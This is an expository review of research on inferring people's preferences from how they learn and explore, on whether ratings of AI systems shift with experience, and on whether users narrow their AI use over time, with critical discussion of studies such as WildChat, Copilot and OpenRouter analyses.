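Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, studied tasks that take several steps. Their simulated learner estimates how good each action is in each situation, starting every estimate at zero. She chooses actions by the standard formula and, after each attempt, moves her estimates towards what she just experienced.

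The observer sees what she does and what outcome follows, but not how much she values that outcome. To infer her values, he considers one possible set at a time. He assumes those are her values, works out what she would have learned from each attempt, and calculates how likely she would then have been to act as she did next. He raises the probability of the sets that make her whole history likely.

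In the main test, the learner moved around a 5 × 5 grid with one hole and two goal squares. Each goal was worth between 0 and 4 points to her, which gives 25 possible combinations, so an observer with no data would give each a 4% probability. After 181 attempts, an observer who treated her as an expert gave the true combination a probability barely above 4%. Treating an expert as a learner was about as bad.

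Giles and Chan judged each attempt separately and found that inference was worst for the earliest attempts and improved as the learner came to behave like an expert. They took this as support for the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording begins. That makes sense if rehearsal brings people's estimates close to the truth. It would backfire for the newsletter writer, because only her first two choices are informative. An analyst who discarded them would see 18 uses of A and none of B.

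The observer did not need to know exactly how the learner learned. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how far the learner credits an action with results that come several steps later. When her true setting was 0.5, observers who assumed anything from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true combination a probability of at least 20%, which is five times the starting probability but far from certainty. Observers who assumed the least accurate settings did about as poorly as if they had ignored learning altogether. These were variants of a single learning model, so the result doesn't conflict with the losses that Chan and colleagues found from confusing quite different strategies.

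Giles and Chan also found that a learner's choices can reveal more about her values than an expert's can. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and each gives out apples and bananas at random. An expert knows that the buttons make no difference, so her presses don't show which fruit she likes. A learner doesn't know this. If she gets an apple from the left button and presses it again, she probably likes apples. If she switches, she probably prefers bananas.

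On the grid, the learner was more informative than the expert when choices followed values loosely (b = 2), but less informative when they followed values closely (b = 10). The learner was also more informative in a task designed so that an expert would behave the same way under all four candidate sets of values. In every case, the observer knew the value of b and how the learner updated her estimates, and could see the outcome of each attempt. A developer with access to the writer's drafts would also see the outcomes, but would not know how she updated her estimates.

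### Assuming that people improve

An observer who doesn't know how someone learns can still assume that she improves. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) used this assumption in *Learning from a Learner* to infer values from changes in a learner's behaviour. If she does something more often than before, and the change is an improvement, it must be worth more to her than she previously realised.

Jacq and colleagues proved that one such change can be enough for an observer to infer values that lead to the same best behaviour as the learner's true values. The observer must know exactly how the learner behaved before and after the change and how her actions affect her surroundings, and the learner must improve in one particular way. In a small grid task that met these conditions, the learner scored −19.7 before the change and 0.7 after it. An observer who inferred her values and then acted on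 them scored 5.7, the best possible score.

The method also worked fairly well when the observer saw only samples of behaviour. It failed on one of four simulated robots, a hopper that often fell over early in training. The observer, guided by the values it had inferred, did worse than the learner had at the start. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the observer had mistaken lying on the ground for one of the learner's goals.

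The same method can fail when people settle too soon. The newsletter writer gains nothing by going from trying both assistants to using only A, but an observer who assumes that she is improving will conclude that A is better.

### Choices that fit more than one explanation

Choices alone often can't show whether a person values an option or is exploring it. Take the earlier example of a better assistant that suffered a penalty for being unfamiliar. The writer's log-odds of picking it were −0.5 after one trial and 0 after four. An analyst who knows that the penalty halved between those two points can write v for the assistant's advantage and k for the initial penalty, and solve two equations:

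v − k = −0.5
v − k/2 = 0

One analyst correctly finds that v = 0.5 and k = 1. Another assumes that there is no penalty and concludes that the user's taste for the assistant rose from −0.5 to 0. Both explanations fit her choices perfectly, and more choices at these two points would not distinguish them. The analysts would need other evidence, such as her ratings of the drafts.

The problem is worse once a person settles on one option. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who always picks the same option. Her choices would be equally sensible whether she liked it far more than the others or was indifferent between them all, so any estimate of her values must be wrong in at least one of those cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that if we know only that a learner's average loss per choice shrinks to zero, we can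 find out which option is best for her, but not by how much.

They also analysed the calculation that gave 2.9 in the 19-to-1 example, which takes the logarithm of how often a person picks each option. They proved that the result approaches a person's true values if she chooses by the standard formula with a known b and her own estimates approach the truth quickly enough. The proof doesn't apply to the newsletter writer, because her estimate of B stayed at zero. The guarantee also weakens when a person rarely picks an option.

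*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, because the time at which a learner gives up on an option is evidence of how good that option is. Someone who explores efficiently drops a much worse option sooner than a slightly worse one. The paper shows how to use this timing to estimate how good each option is, for two families of learning algorithm.

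However, their method requires knowing the learner's algorithm. If someone tries options at random for a fixed period and then commits to the best one, their choices show which option won, but not by how much. Even with a known algorithm, halving the error takes at least four times as many trials of the inferior options. Efficient learners try those options so rarely that the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of their total choices, so halving the error could take 100 million choices instead of 100.

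*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) has the more modest goal of recovering what a learner currently believes about the options, whether or not she is right. With the newsletter writer, success would mean correctly finding that she thinks A is better, even though that is not her informed preference.

Even her beliefs are hard to recover once she stops exploring. Under the standard formula, she would pick A 95.3% of the time if she believed it was better by 3 points, and 99.3% of the time if by 5. Over twenty choices, she would pick B about once in the first case and usually not at all in the second, so whether she happens to pick B once could greatly change the estimate. Petriconi and colleagues' method also requires the probability of each choice at each moment. In one set of simulations, they obtained it by having the simulated learner make at least 500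 choices before updating its beliefs, which no human user would do.

People also accept a system's recommendations partly out of curiosity. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) modelled a user who rejects a suggestion only if she is confident that something else is better. If she accepts, she may like the option or may just be unsure about it, so the system learns more from a rejection.

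Yao and colleagues proved that the system can still find a user's best option, but needs many more suggestions than if it could observe her payoffs. In the basic model, cutting the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 0.1% takes about 100 times as many suggestions, compared with three times as many when the system observes payoffs. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022), which gives the user an explicit exploration bonus, similarly treats her response as unreliable when an item is unlike anything she has tried.

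### From simulated users to real ones

All of these learners were simulated or purely mathematical. The two 2026 papers on learners add proofs, and one adds new simulations, but neither tests its method on human choices. The 19-to-1 example shows how a standard model could go wrong, but we don't know how often that happens with real users.

Even a correct model of a person's habits may not help much. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulated a risk-averse user and a system with an exact model of her bias. When the riskier option was better, the system raised her average return from 82.0 to 84.1, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). An unbiased player earned 100.4. When the safer option was better, her bias helped her, and the system lowered her return from 161.4 to 159.2.

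The most direct evidence about real people comes from a shopping study, *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026), which asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, participants could state a preference or first ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

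The sample was small, and a preference stated after one example may not last. Some participants may also have asked for examples out of curiosity. Still, in many of these cases, a system that only asks questions would have received no useful answer or pushed people to make one up.

Saracay and colleagues then tested five AI models as shopping agents, using simulated customers who each had a particular item in mind. Customers could form some preferences only after the agent showed them an example or explained a feature. GPT-5.2 led customers to the right item 57% of the time when they could answer any question about their preferences, but only 28% of the time when they needed an example or explanation to form some of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start and 28% of the time when it had to help customers form them.

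The agents asked many questions and showed examples, but they often described only features that the customer already knew about. None of them volunteered explanations of technical features, so customers never formed the preferences that depended on those explanations. A language model played the customers, and newer models may do better than the agents tested.

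## Do ratings change with experience when the thing rated stays the same?

The shoppers in the sweater study could often state a preference once they had seen an example. People may also revise preferences they have already stated. Suppose the newsletter writer rates an assistant 8 out of 10 in March and 6 in June, even though the developer hasn't changed it and she uses it for the same work.

The two ratings by themselves fit three explanations. As with her earlier switch between assistants, she may have learned something or her taste may have changed. She may also have grown tired of the assistant's style, an example of satiation, in which enjoyment falls with repeated use and often recovers after a break. If she was only tired of the style, her rating would recover after a month without the assistant. If she had learned about faults, her rating would not recover, and hearing about those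 faults in March would have lowered her rating then.

Satiation is also easy to mistake for exploration. Someone who opens a different assistant because she is bored with her usual one leaves the same record as someone who opens it to find out how good it is.

### Fifty comics in half an hour

Short sessions are useful for studying satiation because people's lasting tastes have little time to change. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023), Liu, Zhou and colleagues paid online workers to read 50 comic strips, ten from each of five series, and rate each strip from 1 to 9. Forty people cycled through the series, reading one strip from each at a time, while another 38 read all ten strips from one series before starting the next. Both groups saw the same strips, in the same order within each series. If people's liking for each series were fixed, the two groups' average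 ratings should have differed only by chance.

A series of liberal political cartoons scored 0.57 points higher when the series alternated, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.84. The gap was 0.45 points for conservative political cartoons and 0.29 for a family comic, both also statistically significant. For the other two series, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. All participants finished within half an hour.

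Satiation would explain why people liked a series less after several strips in a row, but it doesn't fit the daily readers' ratings. The 45 people who read comics less than daily rated every series higher when the series alternated, by 0.55 to 1.47 points. The 33 daily readers rated every series 0.39 to 0.69 points higher when they read it in one block. Perhaps regular readers come to like a series more as they read on, while occasional readers want variety.

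Chance could also produce this pattern. The same 20 or so people in each subgroup rated all five series, so a few unusually generous raters in one subgroup would push all five differences in the same direction. Liu and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling individual ratings rather than people, which probably makes the results look more precise than they are.

The experiment also can't separate satiation from general fatigue. In the block order, people read all of the last series at the end of a long session, and the researchers acknowledge that 50 comics in one sitting may have bored people. Nobody read the same strip twice, and each person saw only one order, so the study compares groups and doesn't measure how any one person's opinion changed. It is evidence that a rating depends on what the person has just seen, but it doesn't establish why. Annotators who judge many answers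 from the same few models might show a similar effect, though this experiment didn't test that.

### Rating the same advice two days later

An AI's answer is a cleaner test, because people can rate exactly the same text twice. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed eight people for two weeks with a browser extension. The extension asked them to rate an AI's answer on five-point scales soon after the conversation. If they later opened an email on the same topic with similar wording, such as a hotel booking confirmation after a conversation about travel, it showed them the conversation again and asked for new ratings.

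The extension recorded 182 conversations, mostly about homework, and collected both sets of ratings for 71 of them. The second set came an average of 44 hours after the first.

| Question | Ratings that changed, out of 71 | Rose | Fell | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
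| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

People often revised their ratings, and most of the changes were to less favourable ones. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). Clarity ratings fell 29 times and never rose, so p = 0.068 is a surprisingly weak result. The researchers' test would give that value if it compared people's averages and only four people had changed their minds, all in the same direction. A few participants may therefore account for many of the revisions.

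Some participants had clearly learned something. One repeated an AI's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, then found out that the policy no longer applied. Learning didn't always lower ratings. Another participant read several papers after discussing a school project with an AI, then raised his ratings of the AI's relevance and accuracy.

It is hard to say how many of the other revisions had a similar cause. A matching email doesn't prove the person had acted on the advice. Asking people in the follow-up whether they would now rate the conversation differently may also have prompted them to look for faults. One participant said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily the AI agreed with her, so the study itself may have changed her standards.

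Ordinary inconsistency could also explain part of the pattern. If most of the first ratings were 5 for clarity and 1 for harmfulness, careless second ratings could only move in the unfavourable direction. Gebreegziabher and colleagues note that they can't tell better judgement from changed expectations or hindsight bias. Satiation is an unlikely explanation, since people were judging one past answer, not using it repeatedly. To separate learning from the other explanations, the researchers would have needed a second group that rated the answers again after two days without any chance to use or check them.

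### Talking to an AI or a stranger

People who like an AI system use it more, so a link between use and liking in ordinary records could run in either direction. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random who uses what, as Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) did in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, which reports two experiments with 944 people in the final analysis. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would prefer to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner, whatever their preference. After a five-minute text conversation, participants said whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger next time.

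Of the people who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference appeared both in people who had originally wanted an AI and in people who had wanted a human, so existing preferences can't explain it.

Shi and colleagues emphasise that contact with AI makes people more willing to choose it again. However, based on the group sizes they report, the human conversations appear to have done more to change people's choices. About 68% of those who talked to an AI had wanted one beforehand, and the share choosing AI afterwards was only about 2 percentage points higher. Among those who talked to a human, the share fell by about 17 points, from 62% to 45.5%. This before-and-after comparison is less secure than the comparison between the two partners, because the wording of the two questions differed slightly and the study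 had no group without a conversation.

People's beliefs changed in a way that fits learning. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to a human rated human partners 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected. Those who talked to an AI rated it 1.07 points more emotionally supportive and 0.52 points less judgemental than they had expected. Many people had apparently underestimated their assigned partner. Someone who always picked the AI would have kept her mistaken fear of strangers' judgement, much as the newsletter writer keeps her low opinion of an assistant she has stopped using.

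Five minutes is also too short for much satiation, and probably too short for a lasting change of taste. But participants made their second choice right after the conversation, so a pleasant chat could have raised their opinion for only an hour or so.

Assigning partners also showed that ratings depend on whether people chose what they are rating. People rated AI conversations more highly than human ones mainly when they had asked for an AI. Those who had wanted a human but got an AI gave ratings mostly similar to those for human partners. Yet when a language model scored the AI's replies for empathy, the scores did not differ between people who had wanted an AI and people who hadn't. In ordinary use, nearly all ratings of an AI come from people who chose it, so those ratings may overstate how much others would like the same replies.

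### A month of daily conversations

The same paper reports a longer study, run with OpenAI, that tested whether such changes last beyond a single sitting. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick more than one option. Overall, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

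| Daily topics | Chose AI: start | Chose AI: end | Chose a human: start | Chose a human: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The non-personal group makes this study more informative than a before-and-after survey. Its members also used ChatGPT every day for a month, but their choices hardly changed, so neither time nor general familiarity with the product can explain the rise in the other two groups. People seem to have changed their minds only if they had experienced the kind of conversation the question was about.

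At the start, the personal group was already 11 points more likely to choose AI than the non-personal group, a larger gap than chance would usually produce in groups of this size. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. The researchers adjusted for people's initial choices and still found a clear difference between the groups.

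This study separates learning from changed taste less well than the short experiments do. People who discussed their problems with ChatGPT may have discovered that it was better at this than they had thought. Or they may have become used to confiding in it, or fond of it, and come to want something they would not have wanted a month earlier even with full information. People whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to choose AI at the end, which fits either explanation. People who already liked confiding in an AI may also have drawn more validation from it.

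Satiation would have had the opposite effect, so if people did tire of daily personal conversations with ChatGPT, other influences outweighed it. But the survey recorded only what people said they would choose, and we would need usage logs to see whether they acted on those choices.

### Asking a different question

People's answers can also change when they have gained no experience. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied what they call "oracular" answers, which give the user a verdict on a personal question. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, an oracular answer tells her to do one, while a less oracular answer might help her think it through. The researchers showed 198 people ten pairs of answers, each with one oracular and one less oracular answer.

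They asked one group which answer they preferred, and this group chose the less oracular one 46% of the time. They asked the other group to imagine wanting to work out their own view of the situation, and to say which answer would then suit them better. That group chose the less oracular answer 53.1% of the time, about 7.5 percentage points more often (95% interval 2.1 to 12.9), though 53.1% was not clearly different from an even split.

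Different people answered the two questions, each on a single occasion, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's preferences change over time. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may want different behaviour from an AI when they consider longer-term goals. The result also provides another possible explanation for changed ratings, besides learning, satiation and taste. A person may judge an answer by one standard just after reading it, such as how satisfying it is, and by another two days later, such as whether it helped her. In the browser-extension study, the follow-up reminded people of what they had done since the conversation, which could have shifted their standard even if they had learned nothing new about the answer.

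### Two years of growing use

People's general views about how AI should behave may be more stable than their ratings of particular answers, comics or conversation partners. In 2023, the people who supplied the PRISM ratings also wrote a few sentences describing the principles they wanted an AI to follow. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited them back in September 2025, and 530 of the original 1,500 took part.

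Daily use of AI among the participants had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used a language model had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. Yet when the researchers showed them what they had written in 2023, 488 people (92%) agreed that it still represented their preferences.

This question made agreement easy, because people saw their own earlier statements and had to disagree with them to report a change. It also came at the end of a study that took 52 minutes on average. Many of the 2023 statements asked for qualities such as honesty, accuracy and lack of bias, which few people would reject even if someone else had written the statement.

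The next step of the survey suggests that some of the 92% had changed their preferences somewhat. When the researchers invited people to edit their statement until it matched their current preferences, 248 (46.8%) made changes. Only 42 people had not agreed with their old statement, so at least 206 agreed with it and then changed it. Some only corrected spelling or grammar, but others added exceptions, dropped rules or set new limits on what an AI should do. The edits were short, averaging 121 characters among those who made any.

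Kirk and colleagues also compared the topics in the original and edited statements. Of 20 groups of topics, only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of people. But this comparison is also biased towards finding stable preferences, because everyone started from their original statement, and anyone who left it unchanged was counted as having the same preferences.

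The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether seeing their old statements made people agree more. The researchers could have asked half of the participants to write a new statement before seeing the old one, or shown some people a stranger's statement. If 85% had agreed with a stranger's statement, the 92% would be weak evidence that individual preferences had lasted. Until someone runs such a test, 92% is better read as a generous estimate of stability. Still, two years of experience seems unlikely to have overturned most people's principles, since more than half changed nothing when directly invited to rewrite them.

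### Which judgements move

People sometimes judge the same thing inconsistently, so some ratings change for no particular reason. In PRISM-X, people talked to four models, then rated and ranked those conversations in one sitting. The model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time. Earlier, people who compared the same two answers twice, three days apart, gave the same judgement 68% of the time. Before experience becomes a likely cause, a study has to show more than frequent revisions, such as revisions that lean in one direction or that differ between groups with different experience.

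By that standard, the emotional-support experiments are the best evidence that experience changes judgements. People's choices changed after they tried something they knew little about, and in the month-long study they changed only when that experience was relevant to the question. The later ratings of AI advice lean in one direction, but they come from eight people and had no comparison group. The comics experiment randomly assigned people to groups, but it shows an effect of order more than of learning.

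Broad principles seem more stable, though part of the contrast may come from how researchers asked. Shi and colleagues asked people to choose again without reminding them of their first answer, while Kirk and colleagues showed people their old answer and asked whether it still held. But the non-personal group in the month-long study answered the same question afresh after 28 days, and the share choosing AI changed by only about one percentage point, which suggests that the method isn't the whole explanation. Individuals could still have switched in both directions, leaving the overall share almost unchanged.

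Group rankings of models can also hold steady as people gain experience. PRISM-X participants first picked a favourite from the four models' opening replies, without knowing which model was which. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes and ranked them. Both times, two models trained on PRISM ratings came first and second, followed by an unmodified model and then one whose instructions included details about the user. Many individual rankings may still have changed.

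This suggests that the newsletter writer will probably still want accurate drafts after her first year with AI, but her opinion of an assistant she has tried twice is much more likely to change. None of these studies followed people's ratings of one unchanged assistant over months of use, and none included a break that would reveal satiation. If her rating falls from 8 to 6 between March and June, the studies give a developer reason to suspect that she has learned something, but the developer can't confirm it from the two ratings.

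## Do people narrow how they use AI systems over time?

A log of the newsletter writer's use between March and June would show whether she kept trying new things with the assistant or settled into a routine. Researchers have looked for such narrowing in people's wording, tasks and choice of AI system. Wording settles quickly, but the evidence on tasks and systems is mixed.

### Wording settles within a few sessions

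*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analyses part of WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. The sample covers 139,535 sessions from 7,955 users between April 2023 and May 2024. The paper separates the request in each session's first message from the wording around it. In "please help me write a cover letter", the request is to write a cover letter and the wording around it is "please help me".

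The researchers then used a language model to measure how far apart any two pieces of text were, with 0 meaning identical. They counted a wording or request as new if it was more than a set distance from everything the person had written before. For 2,032 long-term users, who had at least ten sessions spread over at least 15 days, two formulas closely fit the average totals after n sessions:

different wordings = 1.004 × ln(n + 0.768) + 0.450
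different requests = 0.645 × n + 0.898

After five sessions, people had used an average of 2.2 wordings for 4.1 kinds of request. After twenty, they had used 3.5 wordings for 13.8 kinds. They kept bringing new tasks but mostly asked for them in familiar ways. Different people settled on different wordings, so there is no sign that everyone was discovering one best way to ask.

Users tended to keep using words from their early sessions. Among long-term users who wrote "please" in their first five sessions, the word appeared in 29% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Across 13 such words and phrases, later use was 5.7 to 49.4 times as common among users who had used them early. For an arbitrary letter of the alphabet, the ratio was only 2.2.

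Zhu and colleagues think early sessions shape later habits, but polite people would write "please" in both early and later sessions anyway. The researchers tried to allow for this by giving each person a separate baseline in their statistical model, and the link between early and later word use remained strong. However, whether someone used a word early on is a fixed fact about that person, so the model can't cleanly separate the effect of early sessions from habits people already had. The same problem affects their finding that people with more varied wording in their first few sessions kept using the service for longer, since keen users may do both. The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish causes from their logs.

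A change of model may disrupt these habits. GPT-4 became available on the site in October 2023, and 246 people in the study moved to it from GPT-3.5. They had worded their last few GPT-3.5 sessions similarly, but their first GPT-4 sessions differed from those about as much as a new user's early sessions differ from each other. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as renewed exploration, which would fit the laboratory finding that people explore when they suspect an option has changed.

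But the comparison measured the distance between old and new sessions, not how much the new sessions differed from one another. Someone who immediately switched to a single new wording and kept it would produce the same result. These people also chose when to move, and some may have moved because they had a new kind of task.

Reusing the same wording could affect preference data because people rate the answers that their own requests produce. If the newsletter writer always uses one vague sentence to ask for a draft, her ratings show how well each assistant handles vague requests. She might prefer a different assistant if she gave more detail.

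### Copilot users narrowed, but many WildChat users broadened

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) examined whether people narrow what they use AI for over time. They followed 11,905 people who appeared to be new to Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. An AI classifier labelled each conversation with one of nine purposes, such as summarising a text or looking up a fact, and one of thirty subjects. The researchers split each person's active days into four equal periods and counted the different purposes and subjects in each.

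These counts fell by roughly 10 to 30% from the first period to the last, among both occasional and frequent users. The researchers describe this as a shift from exploration to exploitation. But when they repeated the analysis on a larger version of WildChat, people active on up to 25 days pursued more purposes and subjects over time. Users active on more days showed no significant change.

Several differences between the datasets could explain this. Microsoft identified people by account logins and cookies, whereas the WildChat analysis treated each IP address as one person. If a second member of a household started using the service, the household would look like one person with widening interests. Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, but this wouldn't exclude most families or small offices.

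The two services also attracted different people. Even among occasional users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations on WildChat and 5.1% on Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% on WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot. WildChat ran on Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers, and its occasional users resembled Copilot's most active ones. Some WildChat traffic also came from automated programs that repeatedly sent the same template. The researchers left out data from September 2024 onwards, when this was most common, but some automated traffic remained in the earlier data.

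The Copilot result is therefore better evidence about typical users, though it covers only one product over six months. It may also overstate the narrowing, because the number of subjects someone covers depends partly on how many conversations they have. Suppose someone is equally likely to talk about any of five subjects in each conversation. If she had eight conversations in the first period and six in the last, the number of subjects she covered would fall from 4.2 to 3.7 on average, a drop of 11%, even though her interests hadn't changed.

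### How a population can narrow when nobody does

Copilot users as a group changed much more than individuals did. Between the first and last ten days of the study, simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of all conversations, and requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson found that people who joined later drove these trends by using Copilot differently from the start.

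A changing mix of users can also look like narrowing. In an invented example, broad users use a service for six kinds of task a month, narrow users use it for two, and no one's habits change. The service has 500 of each in January. By June, 300 of the original broad users have left, and 200 new broad users and 800 new narrow users have joined. The average falls from four kinds of task per user to about three.

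| People counted | Broad users | Narrow users | Average kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in January | 500 | 500 | 4.0 |
| Everyone in June | 400 | 1,300 | 2.9 |
| January users still there in June | 200 | 500 | 3.1 |

The average falls by 26%. Leaving out the newcomers doesn't solve the problem, because the 700 remaining January users still average only 3.1. The analyst has to compare those 700 people with their own January average, which was also 3.1. Hicke and Tomlinson compared each person with their own earlier behaviour, so a changing mix of users can't explain the narrowing they found on Copilot.

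This comparison still omits people who left, who are unlikely to be a random sample. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports that in logs from Asta, an AI tool for scientific research, first-time visitors who gave a thumbs-up were likely to return, while those who did nothing were the least likely to. As with average ratings, the users who remain are probably more satisfied than those who left.

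Some population figures point towards broader use. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Anthropic, 2026) found that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai made up 24% of conversations in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026. This share could have fallen without any individual broadening their use. Part of the change came from programmers moving their work to other Anthropic products and from an influx of casual users. Fewer conversations were about coursework, partly because some students were on holiday.

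Anthropic also compared users by how long ago they had signed up. The top ten tasks made up 20.7% of use among those who had joined at least six months earlier and 22.2% among newer users. But a group can cover many tasks even if each member does only one, so this doesn't show that experienced users have broader habits. Anthropic points out that early adopters may differ from later ones, and that it can't observe people who signed up a year ago and have since left.

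### Some early users of a model stay much longer

OpenRouter lets customers send requests to hundreds of AI models through one account. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) grouped OpenRouter customers by the month they first used a model and tracked how many kept using it. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it five months later, a much higher share than among those who started later. For GPT-4o mini, only the group that started in its launch month, July 2024, stayed in large numbers. No group did so for Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick.

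The researchers call this the "Glass Slipper" effect. They argue that customers stay with the first model that solves their problem because they build software and habits around it and have little reason to switch when other models catch up. This is plausible, but the researchers had no access to the text of requests, so they couldn't check whether the customers who stayed had solved a problem that earlier models couldn't. People who try a model as soon as it comes out may also be heavier users with more reason to stay.

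Two of the paper's five authors, including the lead author, work at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the other three work at OpenRouter. The paper recommends that investors treat this kind of retention as a sign of lasting advantage. Both companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion, so the explanation needs independent testing even if the counts are accurate.

Even a retention curve that levels off doesn't show that customers are growing more attached. Suppose 40% of a group each have a constant 2% chance of leaving in any month, and the other 60% each have a constant 60% chance. In the first month, 37% of the group leaves. In the fifth month, only 4% of those remaining leave, because most of the people likely to leave have already gone.

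Groups of users who stay with a model are also the exception. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), a finance paper, used OpenRouter records from January 2024 to April 2026 and found that only about 5% of accounts that tried a model were using it in the twelfth week afterwards. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 40% above, because someone who uses a model once a month would count as active in every month but not in most weeks.

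People who stop using a model may still use another from the same developer. For five leading developers, 6 to 13% of new accounts were using a model from that developer in the twelfth week. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that a new version of Claude Sonnet seemed to take most of its use from older versions of Claude Sonnet. A log that treats each version as a separate option would record such an upgrade as a switch, while a log that records only the brand would miss it and might make users look loyal for years to a product that had changed several times.

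Some customers keep using older versions. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that an older Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba was still in demand after newer ones had come out. Companies may have tested their software with the old version and see no reason to repeat the work. According to the paper, though, data from a single point in time can't establish that inertia is the cause. Researchers would need to follow the same customers before and after a new model's release.

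The OpenRouter records suggest that customers try many models but often settle on one for a given job. The average account used more than five models, and 70% of accounts used models from at least two companies. But only 35.8% of applications (programs that send requests through OpenRouter) used more than one model in the latest month Borri and colleagues examined. The gap is partly due to the account figures covering a much longer period. By the end of the records, about half of all text processed came from requests in which the model called an outside tool, so software may often repeat a choice that a person made once.

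A few customers come back after leaving. Aubakirova and colleagues found that some groups of DeepSeek users shrank and then grew again. They suggest that people had tried the alternatives and decided DeepSeek suited them better. If so, their return is better evidence of an informed preference than their original choice. But the logs don't record why they returned, and a lower price could also have brought them back.

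### Most people in the surveys use several assistants

People who chat with AI directly also commonly use more than one system. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked people in late 2025 which assistants they had used in the past six months. Of 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two and 52.9% at least three. In *LLMartini* (2025), 93% of 383 respondents used two or more models, and most of those used exactly two.

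Neither sample represents the general public. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through Reddit groups about technology and through professional networks, and about 80% of their respondents used AI daily. The average age in the other survey was 24. The six-month question would also count someone who opened a second assistant only once.

Someone who uses several assistants may no longer be exploring. For *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten people aged 23 to 29 to keep a four-day diary of their AI use, then interviewed them. All ten had a main model and turned to others for particular purposes, such as checking facts or polishing text. The researchers recruited only people who regularly used at least two services, so the study can't show how common this pattern is.

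The interviews suggest why people settle on one model. One participant chose Claude for writing after a good first impression and had trusted it for that ever since. Four sometimes stayed with a familiar model because they would have to explain their background again to another. Three sometimes blamed their own prompts when an answer disappointed them, and rewrote the request instead of trying another model. People who do this may be right about the prompt, but they won't find out whether another model would have understood the original request. Friends' recommendations, experts' posts or benchmark scores led others to reconsider.

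First experiences may also affect ratings. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had started with another assistant rated it 2.82. The researchers suggest that people judge later assistants against their first. But many people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it, leaving mostly satisfied people in the first group. The researchers surveyed each person only once, so their data can't separate these explanations.

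A single company's log can be misleading when people divide their work between assistants. Suppose the newsletter writer uses her first assistant for drafts, headlines and research, then moves the research to a second. The first company sees her go from three uses to two, although she does as much with AI as before and has tried more assistants. The Copilot study has the same weakness, because it had no data on what people did elsewhere.

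### When narrowing is a good fit

Someone who has tried an assistant for ten purposes and found it useful for six should narrow her use. She may have stopped exploring too soon, as some people do in laboratory tasks, or she may have learned all she needed to. Zhu and colleagues ask whether people stop exploring because they are satisfied, or are satisfied only because they haven't seen that a better answer was possible. WildChat contains no ratings, so researchers can't tell which from its logs.

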